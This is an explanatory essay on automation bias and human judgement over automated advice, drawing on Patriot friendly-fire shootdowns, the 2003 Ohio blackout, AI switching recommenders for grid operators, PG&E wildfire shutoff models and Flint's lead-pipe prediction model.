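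An IFF reply would have prevented the classification, but the battery received none. The Tornado's encrypted military mode had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler mode, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring unit and could not see the wider air picture.

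The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms. They followed the rules of engagement and made a commission error.

After this loss, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they kept the launchers on standby while the batteries' computers stayed in automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes what happened on 2 April. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, led the Army's later effort to improve its operators' vigilance. In his account, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered the batteries to bring their launchers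 to ready, intending only that they prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor hit it, killing Lieutenant Nathan White.

NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported, citing the official summary, that two batteries had each detected an incoming Iraqi missile. The second battery's detection added little evidence if the same interference had affected both radars. The summary did not explain the misidentification. Hawley's account explains it better, since a jet does not fly much like a ballistic missile. In his account, nobody knowingly decided to fire. The officer had the authority to hold the launchers back, but did not know, or had forgotten, what the order would do.

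The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, noted that Patriot crews engaged nine real ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. With about 60 Patriot units watching, there were millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. Hawley counts eleven engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft. The nine correct engagements were all of ballistic missiles, so they gave no evidence that the computer could recognise an anti-radiation missile, even though a crew could reasonably have thought the system reliable on its overall record.

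In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, the physicist Theodore Postol made a simpler argument from the base rate that, since Iraq's air force was not flying, Patriot crews never had a reason to fire at an aircraft. He was right about aircraft, but his argument would not have helped either crew, because both believed they were facing a missile. A warning that most fast-moving objects near a coalition air base were coalition aircraft might have helped the first crew.

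### How much doctrine and training explain

Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army and Navy instilled opposite habits in crews operating similar systems. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis both have modes that range from manual identification to automatic firing. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and training relied on rote drills. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War added to crews' trust in the system. The Navy gave several sailors the job of identifying each aircraft, taught them that equipment could fail and made them responsible for the result.

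Hawley's history of Patriot supports the argument about the Army. When the system entered service in 1984, Army guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. The mode's control logic came from Safeguard, a system for defending against nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where nobody expected friendly aircraft. Crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the Army then came to rely on it while reducing its operators' training and experience. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 working paper. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army conceded that twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened some of the skills needed to follow other air traffic.

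The case about the Navy is weaker. The training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote on faulty IFF equipment dates from 1991, so it cannot show what the Navy taught the Vincennes crew three years earlier. The manual is not especially cautious either, since it instructs sailors to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and the correct reply does not come.

The Army's job also differed from the Navy's. A ballistic missile may leave too little time for a person to work through an engagement, so the Army had a good reason to use more automation. It had less reason to use as much when the target might be a friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board made much the same criticism, describing Patriot's operating methods as a poor match for the conditions in Iraq.

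The two crews also had different information. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a definite but wrong classification from the system, no IFF reply and no other air picture for comparison. More sceptical training might have persuaded them to wait, but they had little to check the warning against. On Vincennes, evidence that the aircraft was climbing was available a few feet away, and the crew needed a better display and someone assigned to confirm altitude reports. Trusting Aegis completely would have corrected the false report of a descent, but the crew would still have had to identify the type of aircraft approaching them.

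A later accident makes the contrast between the services less clear. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, also an Aegis ship, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Janes reported that the Navy blamed too little joint training with the carrier group, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning colleagues speaking up when they see a mistake. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that Houthi forces had attacked the group with drones and missiles earlier than its crews expected. These findings support the view that training matters, but also suggest that the Navy's preference for human judgement does not by itself protect friendly aircraft.

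Doctrine and training therefore explain much of what went wrong with Patriot but little of what went wrong on the Vincennes. Nobody can measure how much they contributed from these accidents, because the mission, the time available and the quality of the data also differed. The operating mode had the clearest effect in the F/A-18 case, where the same order would not have caused a launch in semi-automatic mode.

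### What changed afterwards

After the Vincennes inquiry, the US defence secretary approved most of Fogarty's recommendations. They included an option to show altitude on the large screens, a way to make the IFF query follow the selected aircraft, and a study of stress in ships' control rooms. Fogarty also suggested live-fire exercises in which some drones would fly like airliners. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Crist had given the air-warfare officer a letter of censure for failing to check what he told the captain, but the secretary had it withdrawn, and nobody was punished.

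The British inquiry led to changes for the Tornado. The Royal Air Force's strike commander recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a controller after take-off, and that the cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. In the United States, the Defense Science Board called for repairs to the encrypted IFF mode, better links between air-defence units and more operator control over Patriot's main actions. The board was puzzled that nobody had fixed IFF after it performed badly in many exercises.

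The quickest change came after the F/A-18 shootdown, when the US Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get permission. The rule prevented further false alarms from killing anyone, but it greatly increased the risk of missing a real attack, and it was luck that no more missiles came. The Air Force still held the authority to approve firing when Hawley wrote in 2017.

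The Army increased oversight of firing decisions, added similar incidents to its training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army accepted the system could be wrong. But the Army had not made training much longer, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became expert. In tests of new Patriot software, crews still made the same kinds of error when events did not follow the script.

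## The 2003 blackout and AI advice in power-grid control rooms

Unlike the Patriot crews, who acted on false warnings in 2003, operators at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy got no warning from their computers in August of that year as their transmission lines failed one after another. They took no action to stop the failures, and the blackout that followed hit an area of about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion for the cost in the United States alone.

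Grid operators depend on a set of control-room programs, called an energy management system, to monitor the grid using sensor data. Its alarm processor alerts operators when a line disconnects or a measurement passes a limit. A state estimator combines the available measurements with a mathematical model to work out voltages and power flows across the network. Contingency analysis then simulates the loss of one line or generator at a time. Engineers call a grid N-1 secure if it could lose any single element without overloading the rest.

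### How Ohio lost its alarms

FirstEnergy, which ran its own lines, and the Midwest ISO (MISO), the regional operator that monitored the wider area, should both have noticed the trouble. The table follows the Task Force's timeline, with times in Eastern Daylight Time.

| Time | Grid and computers | People |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimator produces a large error | An analyst turns off its automatic runs to fix it, forgets to turn them back on and goes to lunch |
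| 13:31 | A 597-megawatt generating unit shuts down | FirstEnergy runs no contingency analysis |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls | Operators carry on without alarms |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line touches a tree, disconnects and reconnects | The neighbouring utility, AEP, telephones to ask about it |
| 14:41–14:54 | The server running the alarms fails, then its backup | The computers page FirstEnergy's IT staff, who do not tell the control room |
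| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line hits a tree and disconnects | Neither control room notices |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line does the same | MISO calls four minutes later about an overload |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton disconnects for good | An operator tells the IT staff that nothing seems to be updating |
| 16:05:57 | The Sammis–Star line disconnects | The cascade begins |

The three lines that hit trees were all within their emergency ratings, the first at only 44 per cent of its rating. Trees had grown into the space that FirstEnergy should have kept clear. Each line failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines, and at 15:39 the smaller lines around Akron began to fail.

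FirstEnergy's alarm software had stuck on a single event, and new data piled up behind it until the memory buffers overflowed. The software could not alert anyone that it had failed. When the main server failed, the program moved to the backup still frozen, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. IT staff restarted the main server at 15:08, saw diagnostics showing every process running, and thought they had solved the problem. They did not check with the operators, and the alarms were still frozen.

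The rest of the energy management system kept collecting accurate data and sending it to MISO and AEP for most of the afternoon. As on the Vincennes, the correct information was available, but without alarms the operators would have had to search many separate screens for it, and they didn't know they needed to.

MISO's staff also believed for a time that their software was working. The analyst had good results by 13:07 and thought the problem was solved, but nobody noticed until about 14:40 that the state estimator was no longer running automatically. When staff turned the automatic runs back on, the estimator failed again because its model still included a line in southern Ohio that had disconnected at 14:02. The MISO operator mistakenly told the engineer that this line was in service, and they lost another 20 minutes before a call to PJM, the neighbouring regional operator, corrected the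 mistake. The estimator was fully automatic again at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

### Why silence looked like safety

Phone calls could have made up for the missing alarms. AEP called at 14:32 to say that the Star–South Canton line had disconnected and reconnected, and called again at 15:19 with confirmation from the site. FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had received no alarm and so saw no problem. A minute later, AEP's staff decided to treat their equipment's reading as a "fluke". From 15:35, power plants called too, including the Perry nuclear plant, whose operator said, "I know something ain't right." FirstEnergy's operators started to suspect a fault, but outside their own system, and as late as 15:56 one of them said, "AEP must have lost some major stuff."

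This was an omission error, because the operators failed to act when the machine gave no alert. Silence from an alarm system is good evidence of a healthy grid only if the alarms are working, because a failed system is also silent. Suppose a neighbour's call alone would make it 90 per cent likely that a line had disconnected. If the alarms are certain to be working and miss one event in a thousand, their silence cuts that probability to about 1 per cent, and the operator is right to doubt the caller. If there is instead a 5 per cent chance that the alarms have failed, the probability falls only to 31 per cent. The conflict between the call and the silent alarms also raises the chance that the alarms have failed from 5 to 34 per cent. Under these assumptions, one call was enough reason to check the alarm system.

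FirstEnergy's staff had reason to allow for such a failure. Their alarms had stopped before, and one employee told investigators that this was not unusual. Staff therefore trusted the absence of alarms more than the software's record warranted.

Automation bias is only part of the explanation. The Task Force thought the most critical cause of delay was that FirstEnergy's operators did not share what they heard. They worked on opposite sides of a hallway, kept separate handwritten logs and had little emergency training. The control room also lacked a wall map of the grid, which might have shown the lost lines. The utility had a contingency analysis program, but nobody consulted it that afternoon.

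If the operators had understood the danger, they could have relieved the lines by deliberately cutting off some customers, which engineers call load shedding. The Task Force's simulations indicated that shedding 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 would have prevented the wider blackout. That was about 12 per cent of FirstEnergy's load, while the blackout affected an area with 61,800 megawatts of load.

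The action threshold from the cargo example gives a rough idea of how sure the operators needed to be that a cascade was coming before they cut load. Suppose they count only megawatts, and assume that shedding always works and that all outages last equally long. Shedding then loses 1,500 megawatts whether or not a cascade was coming, and a miss loses 61,800. The threshold is 1,500 / 61,800, or about 2.4 per cent, so even a small chance of a cascade would have justified the cut. But FirstEnergy might not have been able to make the cut in time, because it could disconnect few of its customers by remote control and had no automatic scheme for doing so.

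### Why some equipment must act without people

Once Sammis–Star disconnected, nobody could have stopped the cascade by hand. Within seven minutes it had spread across much of the north-east, and more than 508 generating units had shut down. Protective relays, devices that disconnect equipment when they detect a fault, triggered nearly all the disconnections in those minutes.

The commonest kind on transmission lines calculates apparent impedance, which is voltage divided by current (Z = V / I). A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so Z falls sharply. The relay compares Z with three zones:

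- Zone 1 covers the nearest 80 per cent of the line, and the relay disconnects the line without any deliberate delay.
- Zone 2 reaches slightly past the far end, with a short delay so that a closer relay can act first.
- Zone 3 reaches well beyond the line, as a slower backup in case other relays fail.

Relays open breakers automatically because a person could not read the measurements and act quickly enough to protect a line from a short circuit. The drawback of acting so quickly is that relays can respond to an overload as if it were a fault. Before Sammis–Star disconnected, the voltage at one end was about 91 per cent of normal and the current was 120 per cent of the line's rating. Apparent impedance had therefore fallen to about three-quarters of its value at normal voltage and rated current (0.91 / 1.20), although the line had no short circuit. Zone 3 relays on many other lines then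 responded to overloads in the same way and disconnected those lines too. The Task Force concluded that these relays sped up the cascade and left less time for people to understand it.

Relays also make errors, and in 2003 they made them on a huge scale. The argument for letting them act automatically is that each relay checks for one narrow condition, using a few measurements from its own line. Engineers choose the settings in advance and can calculate exactly when the relay will act. Waiting for approval would defeat its purpose. A program that recommends how to reroute tomorrow's power relies on forecasts and must balance several goals, and the operator has hours to examine its advice. The need for automatic relays therefore does not justify letting such a program operate switches itself.

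Some utilities in 2003 already had automatic load-shedding equipment, which cut off customers when voltage fell below a set level. Such equipment would have acted in Ohio even though the operators did not know they had an emergency. Engineers would still have had to decide beforehand which customers to cut off and at what voltage.

### What AI does for grid operators now

The oldest use of AI in control rooms is forecasting demand and the output of wind and solar farms. Machine learning suits this task because each day provides new outcomes to learn from. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes more accurate forecasts and real-time recommendations to help operators decide faster.

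The second use is to rank contingencies, or possible failures. Simulating all of them produces more results than anyone can read, so software sorts the failures by the overload each would cause. The third use is to recommend remedial actions, often changes to how lines connect inside substations. Such switching costs far less than paying a power plant to change its output, but the number of possible combinations is enormous.

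Newer systems use language models to work with engineering software. In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, Picault and Goubet (2026) propose an assistant that runs several simulation tools for engineers, and suggest it could help trainees when experienced operators are too busy to teach them. According to the software vendor OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, the California grid operator already uses AI agents every day to help manage outages, and people keep the final authority.

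Tools that recommend switching actions have made slower progress in control rooms. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, reviewed the available tools and found that trials were promising but still limited to test environments or a small support role in control rooms. The tools had underdeveloped screens and did not connect to the operators' main systems.

### GridOptions, from forecast to switch

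TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid, has put one such tool into service. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version, which covers nine substations in a part of the 110-kilovolt network where new solar farms strain the lines. Operators use it in the evening to prepare for the next day. Its developers call it AI, but this version uses simulation and search and contains no learned model.

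The program first takes the grid model and the next day's power forecasts. It uses a fast approximation to calculate the flows for every permitted arrangement of the substations at each time step, with all elements working and with one lost. It discards arrangements that would overload a line and favours those that stay safe for many hours.

Next it builds whole-day plans. Each possible arrangement at each time is a point on a graph, and moving from one point to the next has a cost:

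cost = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₅c₅

The five c terms measure line loading in normal operation, line loading after a failure, how often the arrangement changes, how far it departs from the standard one and how much switching each change needs. The w terms are weights, and for any set of them a standard algorithm finds the path through the day with the lowest weighted total. Nobody can say in advance how much extra switching a given reduction in loading is worth, so the program tries many sets of weights. It groups similar plans, keeps 20 to 30 that differ from one another and checks these with the full simulator that TenneT uses daily.

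The operator sees a table of plans showing the heaviest line loading at each time step, coloured yellow or red if it passes a warning level. Opening a plan shows the simulated failures and the switches that would have to move. The operator can accept a plan, choose the standard arrangement or ignore the list. On the ten-level scale of automation, this is level 3, where the computer narrows the options to a few. The program's designers keep some practical control, because the operator never sees the arrangements it filters out.

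TenneT soon found it impractical to produce a new set of plans every day, because the calculation was slow and operators had to understand each unfamiliar plan before they could safely use it. The first deployment therefore tested a fixed shortlist against each day's forecast, and staff revised the list with the operators about once a month. Faster computing would shorten the calculation but not the operators' review. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) had already demonstrated an assistant that suggested switching actions in under a second, on a simulated grid from a competition series run by the French operator RTE. There too, a person made the final decision and would need far longer than a second to check each suggestion.

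Viebahn and colleagues report that, in simulation, fairly simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent, which is a useful gain. They do not report how often operators accepted a plan or whether the rejected plans were worse.

In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) assess GridOptions for AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power, rail and air traffic control. They distinguish full human control with AI assistance, joint decision-making, and full AI control, and place GridOptions in the first group. The tool's main weakness is that operators cannot enter a plan of their own and compare it with the recommended ones. It also lacks measures of its own uncertainty and reliability, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues consider necessary before operators can trust it to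 the right degree. Both gaps are understandable in a first version, but they leave operators choosing among the tool's recommendations without knowing how much to trust them.

Operators' reasons for rejecting plans have proved useful to developers. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed proposed grid arrangements to operators and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They turned the answers into rules for the optimiser. These rules should exclude plans that look good in a simulation but would be impractical in a real substation. They could also exclude good plans that operators reject only for being unfamiliar, so developers need to check the operators' reasons.

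### What studies of operators have measured

Koster's master's thesis in design, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (2025), gives the closest view of people working with GridOptions. Koster observed eight TenneT operators over two half-shifts and spoke with four. They compared the tool's suggestions with their own judgement and with other sources, including market prices and the weather.

In one incident, an operator saw the loading on part of the grid rise to 110 per cent, although the forecast showed no congestion there. The operator prepared a backup plan. When the loading reached 120 per cent and set off alarms, the operator tested two ways of rerouting the power and rejected both. Forecasts came only every one to three hours and included no explanation of predicted problems, so operators spent much of their time working out why the forecast differed from the live grid.

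GridOptions uses the same forecasts. If a forecast misses an overload, the tool will not suggest a remedy, and an operator who took the lack of a suggestion as a sign of safety would repeat the Ohio error. Koster's operator avoided it because live measurements gave independent evidence. But Koster also saw operators under pressure narrow their attention, sometimes to a single display of line loading, which suggests that operators are most likely to stop cross-checking under pressure, when it matters most.

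The thesis did not measure error rates or workload. In a survey of everyone who used GridOptions, the tool scored well on almost every measure of user experience, but people can like a tool and still fail to notice its mistakes.

More data exist for nuclear control rooms, though they address different questions. *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026) reports 22 errors in 518 tasks, or 4.25 per cent, with individual rates from 2.33 to 6.98 per cent. The errors were hesitating or giving up, clicking on the wrong window, and copying values incorrectly. If the tasks were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between about 3 and 6 per cent. The experiment tested screens and procedures, so its error rate is a baseline for that kind of work, not a measure of how people respond to AI advice.

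*NuHF Claw* (2026) describes an AI agent that helps nuclear operators follow procedures and estimates their workload. In a simulated emergency in a two-reactor control room, it gave the busiest operator an overall workload score of about 56 out of 100 and the other two about 33 and 37. A computer model predicted those scores, so they are not evidence that the agent made anyone's work easier.

None of these studies gave operators AI advice that was sometimes wrong and counted how often they followed the wrong advice. Such a test would be hard to interpret with a small sample. If eight operators each received one bad recommendation and all eight rejected it, the true rate of following bad advice could still be as high as 31 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The AI4REALNET project may help fill this gap. It has defined 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios and protocols for measuring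 workload and trust, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database.

### What NERC requires

NERC, the organisation that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, makes grid companies and their certified operators responsible for real-time operation. Its standards make no exception for decisions that follow a computer's advice. A company therefore remains answerable for what its operators do or fail to do, even when AI advises them. NERC's policies already gave operators the authority to shed load in 2003. All the FirstEnergy and MISO operators involved were NERC-certified, although the Task Force found that certification had taught them little about emergencies.

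The standards were voluntary at the time of the blackout, and Congress made them enforceable by law in 2005. Since 2018, one of them has required transmission operators to have a monitor that notifies staff when the alarm processor fails. FirstEnergy had no such monitor in 2003. The same standard requires a procedure for judging the quality of the analysis behind real-time assessments, which would cover an AI program that contributed to one. It does not set an error rate for such a program or require a test of whether operators notice when the program's advice is wrong.

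## Risk scores at utilities: wildfire power shutoffs in California and lead pipes in Flint

In 2003 FirstEnergy's operators could have prevented a wider blackout by cutting off some customers, but they did not know they had an emergency. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which serves much of northern and central California, now cuts off customers based on models of the risk that wind could damage a power line and start a wildfire. The city of Flint, Michigan, used risk scores for a slower task, the search for lead pipes under its streets. The city's contractor stopped using the scores in 2018, and digging records can be used to estimate the effect.

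### From wind forecast to power shutoff

Strong wind can blow branches into a live power line, and the sparks can set fire to dry vegetation. In November 2018, a worn part on a PG&E transmission line started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. To prevent such fires, California utilities turn off power lines before dangerous winds arrive, which they call a public safety power shutoff. They must then justify each shutoff to the state. PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Report to the California Public Utilities Commission* (2026) covers a shutoff on 15 July 2026 and explains how the company chose the lines.

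PG&E divides its territory into areas of 0.7 square kilometres. It considers a shutoff in an area only if the forecast meets all of these conditions:

- sustained wind above 19 miles per hour
- relative humidity below 30 per cent
- moisture below 9 per cent in dead twigs and below 12 per cent in thicker dead branches
- a reading below 0.36 on a satellite measure of how green the vegetation is
- a probability above 0.20 that a fire, once started, would become catastrophic

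Two machine-learning models then estimate the chance that a line will start a fire:

P(ignition) = P(outage) × P(ignition, given an outage)

PG&E trained the outage model on every hour since 2008, a period with more than 650,000 outages. Its inputs include wind, the age of the poles and the height of nearby trees. PG&E trained the ignition model on outages since 2015. It multiplies the result by its Fire Potential Index, which estimates from weather, terrain and vegetation how likely a fire is to become large or catastrophic.

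Suppose that an area has a 2 per cent chance of an outage, that 5 per cent of such outages start a fire, and that 25 per cent of those fires become catastrophic. The area's chance of a catastrophic fire is then 1 in 4,000. PG&E plans a shutoff only when more than 140 areas meet its criteria. If 140 areas each had that risk independently, the chance of at least one catastrophic fire would be about 3.4 per cent.

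PG&E's threshold for the combined score is 6. A product of probabilities can't exceed 1, so the 6 must be on the company's own scale. Outsiders therefore can't compare it directly with an action threshold calculated from the losses a fire and a shutoff would cause.

An area can also qualify for a shutoff without a high risk score. Technosylva, a fire-modelling company, runs more than 100 million fire simulations a day for PG&E. If they show flames over 10 feet high and a fire spreading faster than 0.375 miles per hour, PG&E may turn off the power even where a line is unlikely to fail. This rule is meant to cover rare causes, such as animals or flying debris, that the outage model predicts poorly.

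Unfinished repairs and tree work also raise an area's score, so PG&E's maintenance affects how often its customers lose power. The company's latest wildfire plan, which California's Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety approved in February 2026, should help with this. According to the office's *Energy Safety Issues Approval of Pacific Gas and Electric’s 2026-2028 Wildfire Mitigation* (2026), PG&E will clear vegetation around poles twice a year, continue to reduce its repair backlog and use machine learning to find failing equipment.

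### The officer's decision

PG&E's lead meteorologist reviews the models, weather stations, field observers' reports and federal forecasts, then briefs an officer-in-charge, who decides whether to shut off power. The models first showed the danger on July 13, 2026, too late for PG&E to give local agencies the usual 48 to 72 hours' notice. The company ordered the shutoff at 12:30 on July 15.

Before the order, PG&E ran a risk-benefit tool that compares the harm of a wildfire with the harm of a shutoff on each line. A ratio of wildfire harm to shutoff harm above one supports turning the line off. The tool estimates wildfire harm from the people and buildings in the path of a simulated fire. It estimates shutoff harm from the number of customers and the hours without power, with extra weight for customers at greater risk. In July, all 24 local circuits and one of the two transmission lines scored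 above one. The other transmission line had no customers of its own and depended on the one that did.

PG&E's list of inputs to this tool does not include the probability that a line will start a fire. If the calculation also leaves it out, the ratio compares the harm from a fire that may never happen with the harm from a certain power cut. For a line with a 1 per cent chance of starting a fire, a shutoff would then be justified only if the ratio were above 100, rather than just above one. The tool can also underestimate the need for a shutoff, because it simulates only the first eight hours of a fire. PG&E says this can significantly understate the danger, so its meteorologist may recommend a shutoff even when the ratio is below one.

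PG&E's wording makes it unclear how much freedom the officer has to decide. The company writes that no single threshold requires a shutoff, but its flowchart gives "we turn off power for safety" as the outcome if any one of the main criteria is met. PG&E also writes that a high ignition score with a high fire score will "always warrant" a shutoff.

An officer who nearly always follows the threshold may still be deciding, provided the officer has other evidence and would refuse to follow the threshold if that evidence pointed the other way. As with the cargo inspections, a high rate of agreement isn't enough to tell whether this is the case. In July the officer had other evidence, and it was mixed. Two federal forecasting centres rated the fire risk as high or elevated, and the Los Angeles weather office issued a red flag warning for part of the area. The Hanford and Monterey offices mentioned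 elevated fire conditions but decided against a warning. PG&E listed their forecasts among those that supported its analysis.

Officers also have a strong incentive to agree. If one refuses a shutoff and a line starts a fire, the mistake will be public, but nobody can prove that a particular shutoff was unnecessary. PG&E made the larger judgement earlier, when it used 31 years of climate data to set its thresholds and studied how many customers different settings would affect. On the day, the officer's judgement matters most when a score is close to the threshold or outside forecasters disagree with it. A public record of those cases, with the officer's reasons, would be much better evidence of real decisions than an overall approval rate.

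### Fewer customers in the dark

On 29 October 2019, PG&E was cutting power to about 597,000 customers, some 400,000 of whom had been without it since a shutoff three days earlier. Recent shutoffs have been much smaller. An observer's report published by Cal OES (2025), the governor's emergency office, lists five, the largest affecting 21,000 customers. A shutoff in July 2026 affected 5,186. Another that October affected nearly 70,000, about 12 per cent of the October 2019 figure, according to CBS News' *Nearly 70,000 PG&E customers lose power across California amid fire concerns* (2026). About 3,000 customers faced a second shutoff within days, according to CBS News' *PG&E eyes another Northern California power shutoff after weekend PSPS* (2026).

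These figures are for single events, not whole seasons, and the weather differs from year to year, so they don't show how much of the drop came from better models. Changes to the grid also helped. PG&E says that measures such as rerouting power and temporary generators spared about 22,784 more customers from shutoffs in July.

Even a small shutoff can be dangerous. The July shutoff cut power to 151 customers enrolled in a programme for people with medical needs, and to 129 critical facilities. It lasted overnight, and PG&E took an average of 3.6 hours to restore power after the weather cleared. The risk-benefit tool uses past outages, including the 2003 blackout in New York City and Superstorm Sandy, to estimate deaths per million customer-minutes. People in those outages had no warning or were also dealing with a storm, so the estimate may not fit a planned shutoff.

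### The fires that nobody sees

Nobody can observe whether a line that PG&E turned off would otherwise have started a fire. The closest evidence comes from the inspections crews make before turning lines back on. In July 2026, they found no damage or hazards, although gusts had reached 55 miles per hour. After a shutoff that affected about 50,000 customers in August 2021, crews checked 3,200 miles of line. They found at least four cases that could have caused fires, according to PG&E's *PSPS Update* (2021).

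Such counts are only a rough guide. Inspectors can miss a branch that touched a line and blew away without leaving a mark, and some of the damage they find would not have started a fire even if the power had been on. A clean inspection also does not show that a shutoff was a mistake, since even a small chance of preventing a disaster like the Camp Fire could justify it.

Shutoffs can also distort the data used to train the models. The outage model learns from hourly records of whether each place had an unplanned outage, but a line that is off can't have one. Unless PG&E removes those hours or adds the damage its crews found, the model could learn that some of the windiest hours were safe. PG&E gives recent years more weight in training, which would make the error worse.

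### Predicting lead pipes in Flint

In April 2014 a state-appointed manager switched Flint's water supply to the local river, and officials failed to treat the water to prevent corrosion. Lead dissolved into the water from service lines, the pipes that connect homes to the mains. The state and federal governments provided more than $125 million to replace them, but nobody knew which homes had lead pipes. City staff found over 100,000 old index cards in a basement, along with annotated maps. When crews checked lines that these records listed as copper, about a quarter contained another material, usually lead.

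Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues (2018), in *ActiveRemediation*, describe a model that estimated each home's chance of having a hazardous line, meaning one made of lead or galvanised steel. Their method repeats five steps:

1. A program that combines many decision trees estimates the probability for each home from data such as its age, value and location, the city's records and water tests.
2. A second statistical model adjusts the estimate for the voting precinct. Where a precinct has had few digs, the model relies more on the average for the whole city.
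3. Crews inspect some homes with a hydrovac, a truck that exposes the pipe through a small hole using water jets and suction. The method favours homes where the answer would teach the model most.
4. Other crews dig up and replace the lines at the homes with the highest probabilities.
5. The results go back into the model.

The inspections were necessary because the first digs were a biased sample. Officials had chosen homes where they suspected lead, and 165 of 171 had it. A model trained only on those homes would have predicted lead almost everywhere. Even with inspections, the early estimates were too high. In late 2016 the team expected the city to need at least 20,600 replacements, far more than later estimates.

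An inspection cost about $250, and digging up a safe line by mistake cost about $2,500. Inspecting first was therefore cheaper unless the chance of lead was above 90 per cent, in which case it made sense to send the replacement crew straight away. This calculation ignores the 20 to 25 per cent of hydrovac inspections that failed because the machine could not dig through pavement.

The model was right about 91.6 per cent of the 1,606 homes held back from training. Always guessing "hazardous" would have been right nearly 80 per cent of the time, because that share of homes in the data had hazardous lines. The test may also have been too easy, because the held-back homes were chosen at random and many had neighbours in the training data. Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz (2020) later kept whole neighbourhoods separate in *Getting the Lead Out* to avoid this problem.

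### A year without the model

In late 2017 Flint hired AECOM, an engineering firm, to run the programme. AECOM did not use the model's predictions, and the share of digs that found hazardous lines fell sharply. The first two rows use the counts in Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019). The last figure comes from BlueConduit's *Flint replaces more lead pipes using predictive model, researchers say*, a post by the modellers' company.

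| Period | Homes checked | Hazardous lines found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2017 | 8,833 | 6,228 | 70.5 per cent |
| 2018, to mid-December | 10,531 | 1,567 | 14.9 per cent |
| 2019, after the model's return | not given | not given | about 70 per cent |

Eric Schwartz, one of the modellers, told Michigan Public (2019) that the rate fell from a higher starting point, "80-some-odd percent". That figure and the 70 per cent figure are probably based on different counts. Abernethy and colleagues report 81.2 per cent up to September 2017, but only for visits where a crew intended to replace the line. The 70 per cent figure seems to include inspections as well, so it is the fairer comparison with 2018.

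The model was only partly responsible for the earlier success. Abernethy and colleagues write that the model strongly influenced which homes the city inspected but had less effect on which lines the city replaced, because those choices were more political. Michael McDaniel, who ran the programme until 2017, also concentrated on older neighbourhoods where anyone would have expected lead.

### Were the lead pipes running out?

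In BigDATAwire's *How Data Science Is Fighting the Flint Water Crisis* (2020), Webb said the success rate fell because "our model stopped being used", and he rejected the explanation that crews had already found most of the lead. The digging records mostly support him.

Between January and August 2018, crews dug at only 163 homes in the Fifth Ward, where the model predicted the most remaining lead, and found lead at 156. In the Second Ward they dug at 1,220 homes and found lead at 46. If the city had been running out of lead pipes, the Fifth Ward would have had few left. Webb and colleagues found the same pattern among precincts. In 2018, the five precincts with the highest predictions had 74 digs in total, while the five with the most digs had 1,565. The rate also recovered in 2019, after crews had removed still more lead, which again suggests that the supply had not run out.

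The shrinking number of hazardous lines explains only part of the fall to 15 per cent in the share of digs that found them, because the share in the Fifth Ward was still 96 per cent. Schwartz estimated in a court filing that between 4,964 and 6,119 homes still had hazardous lines. Adding the 1,567 that crews found in 2018 gives about 6,500 to 7,700 at the start of that year, so even a perfect model could have found lead in only 62 to 73 per cent of the 10,531 digs. The true ceiling may have been lower, since the model tended to overestimate lead. In the five precincts with the most digs, it predicted hazardous lines in about 19 per cent of homes, and crews found them in about 8 per cent.

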